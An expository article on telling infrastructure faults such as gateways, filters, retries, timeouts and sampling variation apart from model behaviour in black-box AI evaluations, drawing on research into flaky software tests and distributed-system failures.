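# Separating infrastructure noise from model behaviour in black-box AI evaluations

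## What lies between a test prompt and the recorded answer

In a black-box evaluation, testers send prompts to an AI model and study its replies without access to the machines that run it or to its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Most testers use an API (application programming interface), a service that lets one program send requests to another over the internet. Many systems other than the model sit between the prompt and the recorded answer. Infrastructure noise is variation in the recorded results that comes from these systems rather than from the model.

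Suppose an evaluator runs a safety test and finds ten log entries marked "refused". The model may have declined all ten prompts, or a filter in front of the model may have blocked them. The provider's servers may also have been overloaded, and the evaluator's own software may have recorded ten failed calls as "refused" because it had no closer label. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for developers who use the company's Claude models, lists three kinds of refusal, not counting overload. The model can decline in ordinary text, a validation check can reject the request with an error, or a safety classifier, a program that screens text for prohibited content, can stop the reply. The third kind arrives as a successful response, so a team that monitors only its error rate will miss it. To tell all these cases apart, the evaluator has to follow a request along its route.

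### One request from harness to grader

The request starts in the harness, the evaluator's own software, which sends prompts, handles errors, runs tools and passes answers to the grader. The harness puts the prompt in a message with the model's name and settings such as the maximum answer length in tokens, the word fragments that a model takes in and produces. If no answer arrives within a set time, the timeout, the harness records a failure, even if the answer would have arrived a minute later. It may also retry, sending the same request again. The client library described in Anthropic's *Claude API errors* retries dropped connections, rate limits and server errors twice by default, with a growing pause between attempts. A harness that logs only what the library returns can therefore record one successful answer when there were three attempts.

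The request next reaches the gateway, a relay that checks it against the customer's allowance and forwards it. Some gateways belong to the provider, while others, such as OpenRouter, are separate services that offer many providers' models through one API. A gateway can reject a request before any model runs, and its reply then carries a status code, the three-digit number that reports the outcome of a web request (200 means success). On Anthropic's API, 429 usually means that the customer has hit a rate limit, a cap on use within a given period, while 529 means that the service as a whole is short of capacity. A burst of 429s, unlike a burst of 529s, therefore suggests that the evaluator is sending requests too fast.

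Behind the gateway, a load balancer spreads requests over many machines. Two identical prompts sent a second apart can land on different hardware, and if one machine in twenty has a wrong setting, roughly one answer in twenty may be odd for no reason visible in the prompt. If the gateway draws on several providers, the machines may not even hold the same model weights. In *compar:IA*, Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) describe the French government's public site for blind comparison of chatbots, which reaches many of its models through such services. They warn that some providers may, without disclosing it, serve quantized copies, which store each weight in fewer bits to save memory.

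The product layer is everything a provider adds between user and model: system prompts (standing instructions that precede the user's text), default settings, memory handling, model selection and filters. A missing system prompt can bias a comparison. On the French site, the open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, at first ran with no system prompt, while the proprietary ones typically came with built-in instructions. Termignon and colleagues think this may have disadvantaged the open models. One open model, Chocolatine, needed a custom prompt to perform comparably.

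Filters are also part of the product layer, but they act at two points. An input filter screens the prompt before the model processes it, and providers report a block in different ways. On Microsoft's Azure service, a prompt that trips the filter produces a 400 error, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. With several recent Claude models, a classifier refusal before any output returns status 200, an empty answer and a `stop_reason` field set to "refusal", according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. An evaluator who sends the same alarming prompt to both services could therefore log an error for one and a success for the other.

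A prompt that passes reaches the inference server, the machine that holds the model's weights and computes the answer. The server's settings limit how much the model can take in and write. *IB²* (Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan, 2026), a protocol for testing AI systems on business tasks, sent the same 128 tasks to one open-weight model through different hosting companies. CoreWeave advertised answers of up to 262,144 tokens, but its server cut them off at exactly 32,768. DeepInfra accepted only four images per request, but the test needed up to thirteen.

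The server's raw product is a list of scores, one for every token that could come next. A sampler converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random, then the process repeats with the new token in place. The temperature, a setting written $T$, controls how far the draw favours the top scorer. If token $i$ has score $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

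If a model can choose between only two tokens, one that opens an answer (score 2) and one that opens a refusal (score 1), the refusal has a probability of 27% at temperature 1 and 12% at temperature 0.5. This probability approaches zero as the temperature does. Sending the same prompt forty times at temperature 1 would yield about eleven refusals even if nothing had gone wrong. Such differences between answers to one prompt are called sampling variation, and they arise because the model draws each token at random.

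An output filter then screens the answer. When Microsoft's filter flags an answer, it returns status 200, sets the finish_reason field to "content_filter" and withholds the text, or in rare cases delivers part of it. If the filter is down or too slow, the answer goes out unfiltered, with a note in a separate field. Problems on the provider's side can therefore also make a product look less restrained than usual, the opposite of the error in the ten refusals.

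Many services stream the answer piece by piece as the model produces it, after sending the status code. If the server fails partway through, the harness has already received a 200, the code for success, and Anthropic warns developers that the error won't be reported in the standard way. A harness that doesn't check for errors inside the stream may record a partial answer as complete.

Finally, a grader, which is a script or a second model, turns the text into a score or a label. By default, Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), treats a classifier refusal like any other model output and sends it to be scored. The refusal typically scores zero, which UK AISI's *Fallbacks* describes as "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task". Evaluators can switch on a setting that raises an error instead.

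### Loud and silent failures

*Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) sorts the faults of gateways that serve several providers into loud failures, which produce an error code, a crash or a timeout, and silent failures, which return a normal-looking success response with damaged or altered content. Pandey and Singh encountered one of each while stress-testing a benchmark for long conversations.

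In one test, a simulated outage caused an obvious failure. A hundred test agents lost their connection at the same time, waited the same fixed interval and all retried at once. Each wave of retries hit the rate limit, and a quarter of the requests failed permanently, even though the outage had lasted only a moment.

One failure raised no errors, and finding it took a special measurement. With five conversations running at a time, the system kept almost every conversation coherent when it switched to a backup provider. With a hundred, the measure of continuity fell to about 28%. The bug was in the testers' own harness, where conversations shared one store of past messages and overwrote each other's entries. The backup model therefore received and replied to fragments of other people's exchanges. Every request returned HTTP status 200 (success), and to someone reading the transcripts, the model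 would have seemed forgetful.

A filter that works as designed is neither kind of failure. How much of the noise an evaluator can detect still depends partly on what the harness records. If it stores only status codes, a Claude classifier refusal is as hard to notice as a silent failure, but saving the `stop_reason` field as well makes the refusal easy to spot.

### Weights, endpoint or product

An evaluator can classify an event in the log as noise only after deciding what the test is meant to measure, which is called the target of evaluation. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), recommends that evaluators specify this target before they develop or run a test. In black-box work, the target can be one of three things.

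An evaluation can test the model's weights, if the question is what the model is able to do at all. It can test an endpoint, which is a network address where one provider serves a named model. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of endpoints, identifies each by its provider, model, service tier, numerical precision, decoding settings and region. An evaluation can also test the whole product that a user meets, including its hidden instructions and filters.

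Evaluators often test an endpoint but publish the score under the name of the weights. In the runs by Stenstrom and colleagues, the same weights scored 26.12 through DeepInfra and 62.25 through CoreWeave. Each host ran the tasks only once, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but neither figure can be treated as the model's score. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), which compared open-weight models across providers, calls the name of a model "not a sufficient operational unit". Evaluators can rent a machine and build a reference setup for open weights, but with closed weights the provider controls the route, the precision and the limits, and Stenstrom and colleagues conclude that evaluators cannot obtain a score for those weights alone.

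A content filter shows how the targets differ. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as the company's Claude Mythos 5 but extra guardrails on subjects such as biology, chemistry and cybersecurity (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Anthropic's own apps automatically sent flagged prompts to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, while the API refused them unless the customer had switched on the same fallback. The testing company Vals AI switched it on because the API refused so many biology and cybersecurity questions, according to its *Claude Fable 5* (2026). *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports the effect on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second when the older model answered the flagged questions, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when every refusal counted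 as a failure.

If an evaluator wants to know how much science the weights contain, the filter is noise and neither score measures that knowledge correctly. The higher score includes another model's work, and the lower one marks Fable 5 wrong on questions that never reached it. Dropping the flagged questions does not help much, because the filter picks them by subject and the remaining questions are no longer a fair sample of the test. If the evaluator wants to know what a customer receives, the filter is part of the product and its refusals are signal. The lower score then describes a customer who calls the API with no fallback, and the higher score describes one who has the fallback on. Refusals are also signal in a test of an endpoint if the filter runs there.

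Such filters can account for most of a result. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that when the successor model took the SRE Bench test, 195 of the 262 tasks required a fallback model. Counting those tasks as failures cut the score from 22.90% to 10.69%, equivalent to 28 solved tasks instead of 60.

### The attribution question

To attribute an anomaly to a layer, an evaluator considers whether the result would have been different if only that layer had changed. If another random draw by the sampler would have produced an answer, the refusal is sampling variation. If the same prompt would have gone through with the filter off, the filter is responsible. If the same request would have succeeded at a quieter hour, the cause is overload.

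More than one layer can pass this test for a single event. When a Claude classifier declines a prompt and the customer has the fallback on, the API sends the prompt to a second model only if that model has capacity. If the second model is overloaded or over its rate limit, the API returns the original refusal, and Anthropic cautions developers that "fallbacks degrade to refusals under load". The ten afternoon refusals could have arisen this way, in which case either a more lenient filter or a less busy server would have prevented them. An evaluator who resends the prompts at night and gets ten answers might conclude that the filter had changed, when only the traffic had. If the harness saved it, a field in the original responses can help show what happened, because it names a model to try when the API has skipped the fallback attempt.

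An outside evaluator can rarely change one layer while holding the others constant. Evaluators control the prompt, the time of day, the harness and often the choice of provider, but usually not the load balancer or the filters. Termignon and colleagues say they cannot verify whether a proprietary model's reply comes from the model alone or also from routing, extra processing or tools. Evaluators can, however, keep evidence that would let the provider investigate. For example, every response from Anthropic's API carries a request ID, which the company asks for when a customer reports a problem with a particular call.

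## What research on flaky software tests found

Software engineers have had to separate real faults from noise for much longer than AI evaluators have. They write automated tests, small programs that run part of a product and check the output, and rerun all of them after each change to the code. A new failure should mean that the change broke something. But a flaky test both passes and fails on unchanged code, so its failures may have nothing to do with the change. Slow servers, lost connections and data left over from an earlier test can cause these inconsistent results, both in software tests and in AI evaluations. Engineers can inspect the code to find the cause, so their studies quantify mistakes that an outside evaluator would struggle to count.

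### How flaky tests cost engineers' trust

Micco reported in *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (2016) that about 1.5% of test runs at Google gave a flaky result and almost 16% of tests had some degree of flakiness. A project could release only when all its tests passed, and an average project had about a thousand tests. At a rate of 1.5%, about fifteen would fail each time, and if the failures were independent, the chance of a clean run would be below one in three million. Someone had to investigate each failure, and Micco describes developers who dismissed a failure as flaky and later found that their code had caused it.

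About 84% of the changes from pass to fail that Google's system observed involved a flaky test. *An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests* (Luo, Hariri and colleagues, 2014) reports that flaky tests caused a far lower share, 4.56%, of the company's 1.6 million daily test failures. Both figures can be correct, because a broken test may fail on every run until someone repairs it. That adds many failures to the daily total but only one change from pass to fail, so the higher rate is the one that applies to an engineer investigating new failures.

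Flakiness also grows with the size of the test. In *Where do our flaky tests come from?* (2017), Listfield counted about 63,000 flaky tests in one week among Google's 4.2 million. Of the tests that engineers had labelled small, 0.5% were flaky, compared with 14% of the large ones. Most of the difference in flakiness between testing tools disappeared once Listfield compared tests of similar size. An AI evaluation in which a model works through a long task with tools resembles a large test. If such a task needs fifty model calls and each has a 1% chance of an infrastructure fault, about 39% of attempts will have at least one fault.

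### Root causes in open-source projects

Luo and colleagues studied what makes tests flaky by searching the version histories of the Apache Software Foundation's projects for commit messages containing "intermit" or "flak". They examined 201 likely fixes from 51 projects and could classify the cause in 161. In 74 cases, the test used the result of another process without properly waiting for it. In 32, parallel threads of the program interfered with each other. Another 19 depended on the order in which the tests ran, usually because one test had changed data that another relied on. The network caused only ten of the 161 cases.

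One test from the database project HBase started a server, paused for two seconds and checked that the server was online, so it failed whenever the server needed longer. The developers made the test wait until the server responded and set an overall limit of 180 seconds. An evaluation harness with a short timeout has the same defect.

These proportions are a poor guide to other systems. *Flaky Test Sanitisation via On-the-Fly Assumption Inference for Tests with Network Dependencies* (2022) summarises later studies in which test order caused 59% of flaky tests in Python projects, while concurrency was the main cause in JavaScript and Android. Luo and colleagues also studied only tests that had been fixed. An AI evaluator can use their list of causes as a checklist, but not to estimate how likely it is that a given failure came from the network.

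### Finding flaky tests by what changed

The simplest way to detect a flaky test is to rerun it, but this is slow and can fail to expose the flakiness. DeFlaker avoids reruns by recording which lines of code each test executes. If a test newly fails but ran none of the changed lines, the change probably didn't cause the failure, so DeFlaker marks the test as flaky. Bell and Legunsen (2018) installed DeFlaker in the build process of 96 Java projects and found 87 previously unknown flaky tests. On past versions of projects, it detected 95.5% of confirmed flaky tests, compared with 23% for the rerun-based detector in Maven, a common Java build tool. Its false alarm rate was 1.5%.

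An outside evaluator can apply this reasoning to the harness. If a new version of the harness changes only the code that grades mathematics answers and the refusal count on medical prompts jumps, the new code did not cause the jump. The evaluator can't apply the same reasoning to the provider's system, because they can't see what changed behind the API or which requests the change affected.

Another tool, iDFlakies, runs tests in different orders. In *iDFlakies*, Lam, Oei and colleagues (2019) applied it to 683 Java projects and found 422 flaky tests in 82 of them. When a test fails in a shuffled order, the tool reruns that order and then the original one. If the test fails again in the shuffled order and passes in the original, it probably depends on order. This pattern held for 50.5% of the flaky tests. The tool at first misclassified 29 tests as order-dependent, but they later both passed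 and failed in the same order, which showed that something besides order affected them.

Repeating the tests in their usual order could never expose an order-dependent fault. Among modules with known flaky tests, 2.7% of runs in the original order contained a failure. Reversing the order of all tests raised this to 50.0%. Practitioners interviewed for *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* (2021) also asked for reruns under varied system configurations. The mixed-up conversations that Pandey and Singh found in their own harness similarly depended on how the tests were run. Five simultaneous conversations hardly ever triggered the fault, so any number of reruns at that setting would have been falsely reassuring. An evaluator who suspects the harness should therefore shuffle the prompts and vary how many run at once.

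### The arithmetic of reruns

Suppose a fault appears in a fraction $p$ of runs, independently each time. The probability of seeing it at least once in $n$ runs is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A fault that appears in 20% of runs will stay hidden through three reruns with probability $0.8^3$, or 51%. Setting the formula equal to 0.95 and solving for $n$ gives the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing the fault:

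$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

| Share of runs with the fault | Chance that three reruns all miss it | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51% | about 13 |
| 5% | 86% | about 58 |
| 1% | 97% | about 298 |

Three clean reruns are weak evidence that a fault has gone away. After 298 clean runs, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the fault affects at most about 1% of runs, but can't conclude that it never occurs.

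The calculation assumes that runs are independent, but flaky failures often are not. *Systemic Flakiness* (2025) examined groups of flaky tests that fail together in the same run. The most common shared cause was an intermittent network problem, followed by an external service that was down or malfunctioning. If a server is down for one continuous fifth of the day, the overall failure rate is 20%, but three reruns in quick succession will nearly always give the same result. The chance that all three pass is close to 80%, not the 51% expected if runs were independent, and the chance that all three fail is close to 20%, not 0.8%. Spreading the reruns over several hours or days gives more information than running them back to back.

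### Measuring how flaky a test is

Facebook, now Meta, looked for tests that were never flaky and concluded that there were none among its end-to-end tests, which run a whole product along with the live services it needs. The company then began to estimate how flaky each test was. Facebook's *Probabilistic Flakiness* (2020) describes a model with two unknown probabilities for each test. The first, $p_b$, is the probability of a bad state, in which the code or an outside service is broken and the test always fails. The second, $p_f$, is the flakiness score, the probability that the test fails when everything it depends on is working.

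The model assumes that the state stays the same between an attempt and its retry. If the system retries a failed test once, there are three possible records:

$$P(\text{pass})=(1-p_b)(1-p_f)$$

$$P(\text{fail, pass})=(1-p_b)\,p_f(1-p_f)$$

$$P(\text{fail, fail})=p_b+(1-p_b)\,p_f^2$$

If the bad state occurs 2% of the time and the flakiness score is 10%, the test passes on the first run in 88.2% of cases, passes on the retry in 8.8% and fails twice in 3.0%. About a third of the double failures are due to chance. Facebook runs the calculation in reverse, using Bayes' theorem to infer both numbers from a test's recent history. This gives a range of plausible values that narrows as results accumulate.

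A test that fails throughout a two-day outage and never otherwise scores near zero, because the failures come in one block and retries do not turn them into passes. The score is high if the same number of failures occur at random. An AI evaluator could use this distinction to tell an endpoint whose failures all fell in one afternoon from one that drops a tenth of its requests all week. However, the model gives only rates and can't identify the cause of any single failure.

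Part of the flakiness comes from the testing software. To measure that part, Facebook compares each test with the simplest possible test in the same framework. The simplest test's flakiness was well below 1% for unit tests, which check one small piece of code, but reached 10% in some end-to-end frameworks. An AI evaluation can do the same by sending a control prompt, whose normal response is well known, alongside the real test items. If a request to repeat one word fails 4% of the time, whatever causes those failures is enough to explain a 4% failure rate on the real items.

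### Why retrying until success inflates a score

Facebook noticed that engineers trust a passing test and rerun a failing one, and had no good theoretical explanation for the habit. It does little harm if the only question is whether the code can pass. In an evaluation that measures how often something happens, it biases the answer. If a model succeeds on a task with probability $s$ and the harness records a success when any of $k$ independent attempts succeeds, the expected score is

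$$1-(1-s)^k$$

If one success in three attempts counts as a pass, a model that succeeds half the time scores 87.5%, and one that succeeds 80% of the time scores 99.2%. This inflates both scores and shrinks the gap between the models from 30 points to less than 12. In a safety test, a harness that resends a prompt after every harmful answer until the model refuses would make an unreliable model look cautious.

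Some published success rates include retries by design. *FlakyGuard* (2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to repair flaky tests, with up to 18 attempts per test. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, the tool would repair 85% of the tests. A rate that includes retries can fairly describe what a user gets, but it is not the model's success rate on one attempt.

Retrying a failed request does not bias the score if the failure is unrelated to the answer, as when an overloaded gateway rejects requests before any model has run, regardless of the prompt. Retrying after a timeout can bias it, because long answers are more likely to hit the time limit. Suppose half of a model's answers are long, and 80% of the long ones and 40% of the short ones are correct. The true score is 60%. If every long answer times out and the harness resends the prompt until it gets an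 answer, only short answers are scored and the score falls to 40%. An evaluator can check for this by logging every attempt, including retries that the client library makes without reporting them, and comparing the score with and without the retried items.

### Real faults behind the flaky label

A team that labels some test failures as noise can mislabel real faults the same way. Of the 161 fixes that Luo and colleagues classified, 38 changed the product's code as well as the test, and 94% of those changes repaired a bug. In some cases, the product itself behaved erratically. In others, the product's bug was constant and only the test was erratic, but the test's occasional failures still helped uncover the bug.

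Rerun rules are prone to hiding real bugs. In 2014, according to Luo and colleagues, Google reran a failing test ten times and labelled it flaky if any rerun passed. A real bug that causes failures in 80% of runs would be labelled flaky 89% of the time. Google later let engineers mark a test so that it reported a failure only after three in a row. Under that rule, a bug that causes failures in half of all runs would be reported 12.5% of the time. Readers of Micco's post asked how often flaky tests were hiding real bugs, and Google (2016) replied in the comments that it kept no accurate count.

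*The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (Haben, Habchi and colleagues, 2023) examines flaky test failures in Chromium, the open-source browser that underlies Google Chrome. Chromium's test system reruns a failing test up to five times. If the test passes on any rerun, the system labels it flaky and lets the build (the compiled browser) go ahead; otherwise it reports a fault. Haben and colleagues collected the results of 10,000 consecutive builds from 2022 and treated these labels as correct. They used the first 8,000 builds to train a standard kind of model that predicts whether a test is flaky from the words in its code, and tested it on failures from the last 2,000.

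The model did very well by the usual measure, since 99.2% of the failures it labelled flaky were flaky. But it also labelled 1,768 of the 2,320 failures caused by real faults (76.2%) as flaky. The first figure could still be high because flaky failures outnumbered real ones by 217,503 to 2,320. A program that labelled every failure flaky would have been right 98.9% of the time while missing every fault.

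Predicting flaky tests more accurately would not have solved this, because the same test can flake in one build and reveal a real fault in another. Of the 2,343 tests that revealed a fault in some build, 38.3% had flaked in another. In 1,766 of the 2,415 builds with a fault (73%), every test that revealed it had flaked in some earlier build, so a team that ignored known flaky tests would have had no warning.

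Haben and colleagues did better when they trained the model on individual failures rather than on tests. The share of real faults it mislabelled fell to 20.3%, although it also recognised fewer of the flaky failures. Adding the run's duration and the test's history of flakiness gave a better overall balance, but the model then mislabelled 42.3% of the real faults. The researchers considered neither version good enough for use. The true share of mislabelled faults may be higher, because a real but intermittent fault counted as flaky from the start if the test passed any of Chromium's five reruns.

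For an AI evaluator, the equivalent mistake is to dismiss a prompt as noisy because it has often run into overload errors. The next refusal on that prompt may still come from the model. Evaluators should therefore keep the prompt in the test and label only individual events as noise, using evidence from each event, such as a status code.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Conventional code is usually designed to be deterministic, and a conventional test has one correct outcome. If such a test gives different results on the same version of the code, something is varying that should not. With a language model, sampling variation is part of the design. A test of the model in the earlier example, which refuses a prompt 27% of the time at temperature 1, would count as flaky even if every server worked perfectly. Intermittent results alone therefore do not indicate an infrastructure problem.

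*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) makes the same point about agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. A failed run may result from a real defect, chance in sampling, the environment or a mixture of these. Language models' output also varies when engineers use them to study flakiness. In *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* (2026), models classified the same tests three times, and up to 25% of the labels changed between repetitions. When an evaluator uses a model as a grader, both the tested model's answers and the grades can vary in this way.

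An evaluator can look for a change in the refusal rate. If the evaluator sends the example prompt in batches of forty, roughly 95% of the batches will contain between six and sixteen refusals. A batch with twelve refusals is within that range, but one with twenty-five needs an explanation, which could as easily be a new version of the model as a fault in the servers.

The difference also makes it riskier to dismiss rare results. An engineer who sees a test fail once in a hundred runs may reasonably suspect the test, but if a model gives dangerous instructions once in a hundred runs, that may be the behaviour the evaluator is looking for. Three reruns would all miss it 97% of the time.

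AI benchmarks can lack even a fixed right outcome. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming ability, are broken, in some cases because they reject correct solutions. Rerunning the benchmark can't reveal such errors, because they recur every time.

Changing the test conditions, which worked well for iDFlakies, is also harder to interpret in agent evaluations. Software tests should give the same results in any order, but an agent whose tool descriptions and error messages have been translated into Chinese has received a different input and may legitimately act differently. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) therefore treats such differences as dependence on the configuration, not as proof of a faulty test. It adds that agents can go wrong in a way that flaky tests do not,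 when a long series of steps fails in one run and succeeds in the next.

Metamorphic testing is a partial remedy. It checks relations between the results of related inputs when nobody can specify a single correct output. An evaluator might require that a model refuse a request about equally often whether the request comes first or last in the batch. If the rates differ clearly over many runs in which each request starts a fresh conversation, the evaluator has reason to investigate the harness or the serving system.

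The timing of failures is still informative too. Separate answers are sampled independently, so sampling does not make unrelated prompts fail together. If ten prompts on different subjects are each refused 2% of the time, and all ten are refused within one minute, chance is not a credible explanation. As with the network faults in *Systemic Flakiness*, the likely cause is something the requests shared. That could still be the evaluator's own harness, and if the prompts had all been about one subject, it could have been a filter working as intended.

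## Intermittent faults in distributed systems

Requests that fail together usually have something in common, but the shared factor can be hard to find in a commercial AI service. Such a service is a distributed system, made up of many machines that cooperate over a network, and any of them may develop a fault for a few minutes and then recover. Engineers have studied such faults since the 1980s, but they could usually inspect the machines afterwards. Only some of their methods are therefore available to an outside evaluator, who can't inspect them.

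### Bugs that vanish on a second try

*Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (Gray, 1985) analysed failures in computers made by Tandem, which specialised in machines that keep running when a part breaks. It distinguished two kinds of software bug. A Bohrbug, named after Bohr's solid model of the atom, fails again on every retry. A Heisenbug, named after Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, tends to disappear when someone looks for it, because looking disturbs the conditions that caused it. Similarly, a compiler fault that affected Claude in 2025 behaved differently when engineers turned on debugging tools.

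Gray conjectured that most bugs in mature software are intermittent ones, known as Heisenbugs, because testing has already removed those that appear every time. The remaining bugs appear only in rare circumstances, such as a full disk, a brief hardware fault or a race condition, where the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. To check this, Gray read the error logs of print-queue software on several dozen systems. When one process hit a fault and stopped, a partner process retried the operation. Of 132 software faults, only one recurred on the retry.

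The figure comes from well-tested software. About a third of the failures reported to Tandem were recurring problems in new products, and AI serving software that changes often may be more like those products. A successful retry is also weaker evidence for an AI evaluator than it was for Gray. It suggests that the cause was temporary but doesn't show where the problem occurred, and if the first result was a refusal, sampling variation alone could explain the change.

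When an evaluator replays a strange conversation on its own, the problem can disappear because the load that may have caused it is gone. A replay is more useful if it matches the original number of simultaneous requests and, if possible, the time of day.

### When health checks and users disagree

*Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) draws on incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud. It defines a gray failure as a state in which at least one user of a system finds it unhealthy while the system's own monitor reports that it is healthy. In one type of incident, virtual machines (simulated computers that customers rent) had severe network problems. The monitor missed these because it relied on heartbeats, regular signals that a machine is running, which travelled through the host computer instead of the faulty connection. Recovery started only after a customer complained.

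In a gray failure, the customer may get a clear error while the provider's monitoring detects nothing. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, found signs of this among 156 serious incidents at a Microsoft service that runs AI models. About 74% of the incidents involved error 500, a general server error, which they attribute to monitoring gaps that let the system send requests to software unable to serve them. A provider's public status page may miss the same failures, so a normal status is weak evidence that an odd result came from the model.

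Gray failures also develop over time. Huang and colleagues describe a common sequence in which a minor fault has no visible effect, then harms some users, and finally takes the system down. The monitor detects the fault only at the last stage. In one storage incident, customers' virtual machines were reporting errors well before the storage service detected a problem. If a provider says an outage began at 14:00, an evaluator should therefore also check results from the hours before it.

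Even inside Azure, engineers sometimes blamed the wrong component. A storage or network fault could cut a virtual machine off from its disk and crash it, and the monitor would attribute the crash to the machine's own software. Teams blamed each other because nobody had clear evidence. Pooling crash reports from many machines and comparing them with a map of the network often revealed the cause, such as overloaded storage or a network switch that had restarted. Evaluators who test the same service from different accounts and regions could similarly pool their records, but they would not have a map of the service's network.

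### Small fault rates over many calls

A rare problem becomes common when one task depends on many machines. Dean and Barroso (2013), in *The Tail at Scale*, imagine a server that usually replies in 10 milliseconds but takes a second or more for one request in a hundred. If a task must wait for 100 such servers working in parallel, the share of slow tasks is

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%$$

Their example concerns slow replies, but the same arithmetic gives the earlier estimate that a 1% fault rate per call affects 39% of fifty-call agent tasks. For runs of 100 calls, the share rises to 63% if the faults are independent. Keeping 95% of such runs free of faults would require a rate of about one fault in 2,000 calls.

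The damage from a fault depends on how the harness responds to it. The table assumes that a model solves 80% of fault-free runs and that any fault ends the run as a failure.

| Calls per run | Runs with at least one fault | Recorded score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 79% |
| 20 | 18% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | 29% |

Two models of equal ability could score 65% and 29% because one works in 20 steps and the other in 100. If the harness retries each failed call once, and the retry is independent, the fault rate per call falls from 1% to 0.01%, and only about 1% of the 100-call runs fail because of a fault. Retries help much less during an outage.

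If one server in twenty has a wrong setting and the load balancer picks a server at random for each call, 92% of 50-call runs will use the bad server at least once. If the load balancer keeps each run on one server, only 5% of runs will use the bad server, but they will use it for every call. An evaluator would see slightly worse results in almost every run in the first case, and a few very poor runs in the second.

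Some remedies for slow servers are unsuitable for evaluations. Dean and Barroso recommend hedged requests, in which a client sends a copy of its request to a second server if the first is unusually slow, then uses whichever reply arrives first. In a Google benchmark that read 1,000 stored values, this reduced the 99.9th-percentile latency from 1,800 to 74 milliseconds and added only 2% more requests. The method works because both servers hold the same data, but a language model can write two different answers to the same prompt, and keeping the first to arrive would favour short ones.

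### Following a request through the system

Google built a tool called Dapper to find which of many machines had delayed a request. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso et al., 2010) reports that a single web search could involve thousands of machines, and that even experienced engineers routinely guessed wrong about the cause of a delay.

Dapper gives each selected request a trace identifier, which every server passes on with any work it sends to other servers. Each piece of work, called a span, also has its own identifier, the identifier of the span that started it, and start and end times. If server A sends requests to B and C, and C sends requests to D and E, Dapper can assemble the five spans into a tree and show, for example, that A was slow because it waited for C, which waited for E.

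Tagging each message with the identifier of the request that caused it requires access to the software on every server. Without that access, engineers can only use statistical inference from timing to work out which messages belong together, which Sigelman and colleagues say needs more data to be accurate. An outside evaluator has even less information, because they see only the first request and the final response.

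Tracing has limits for the provider as well. A trace can show which server was slow but not why, for example when a request was stuck behind others in a queue. If a server processes several requests as a batch, as AI services commonly do, Dapper may attribute all the work to one of them. Dapper's first production version also recorded only about one request in 1,024. A provider that sampled at this rate would probably have no trace of a single call that an evaluator asks about, so a report that lists many affected calls is more useful.

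### Five faults in model gateways

Pandey and Singh apply this tradition to gateways that connect applications to several AI providers. Besides dividing faults into loud and silent, *Failure Atlas* sorts them into five layers according to where they start:

- **Network and transport:** the connection between the application and the provider.
- **Streaming and protocol:** the delivery of an answer in pieces.
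- **State and session:** the stored record of a conversation.
- **Model behaviour:** the text itself, including changes caused by an unannounced switch to a smaller model.
- **Governance and cost:** rate limits, retries and spending controls.

The catalogue contains five faults, two from the researchers' own tests and three from public bug reports.

| Fault | Layer | Class | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
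| One blocking operation freezes the gateway | Network and transport | Loud | Bug report |
| Separate tool calls merge into one | Streaming and protocol | Silent | Bug report |
| Simultaneous requests overwrite a conversation | State and session | Silent | Own tests |
| A counter of active requests never goes down | Governance and cost | Loud | Bug report |
| Clients retry in unison | Governance and cost | Loud | Own tests |

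When a model calls two tools at once, each piece of the streamed answer carries a number that shows which call it belongs to. A bug in LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, labelled every piece as call zero, so the application joined the instructions for two files into one invalid string and saved it in the conversation. The merged calls could easily be mistaken for an error by the model. The error appeared only on the next turn, where it looked like a network problem.

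The faulty counter made the gateway return a misleading status code. The gateway added one to the counter when a request began and subtracted one when it ended, except after some provider errors. Eventually the counter reached its limit, and the gateway rejected every new request with error 429 although none was in progress. An evaluator would normally take a 429 to mean that requests were being sent too fast. If the errors continue after a long pause in testing, a stuck counter becomes a more plausible explanation.

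### How a conversation loses a turn

*Failure Atlas* studies the overwritten conversation in more depth. The harness handled many requests at once and switched to another whenever one was waiting for a model. Suppose that requests A and B belong to the same conversation, which has six stored messages:

1. A reads the six messages, adds a new one and calls the model.
2. While A waits, B reads the same six messages, adds a different one and calls the model.
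3. B's answer arrives first, and the harness saves a history that includes B's turn.
4. A's answer arrives, and the harness saves A's version over the top. That version never contained B's turn.

Both calls return status 200, but the next request omits B's turn, so the model appears to have forgotten it. In the stress test, the harness also mixed up messages from different conversations.

The harness exposed the fault because every conversation had a known correct answer. In *ContinuityBench*, Pandey and Singh (2026) put a fact in the first message, such as a preference for Thai food, and followed it with unrelated chat. They then simulated a provider failure just as the user asked about the fact, so a backup model had to answer. When the success rate dropped under load, they checked the logs and found the mixed-up messages. They fixed the fault by giving each conversation its own copy of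 the history before the harness switched to other work.

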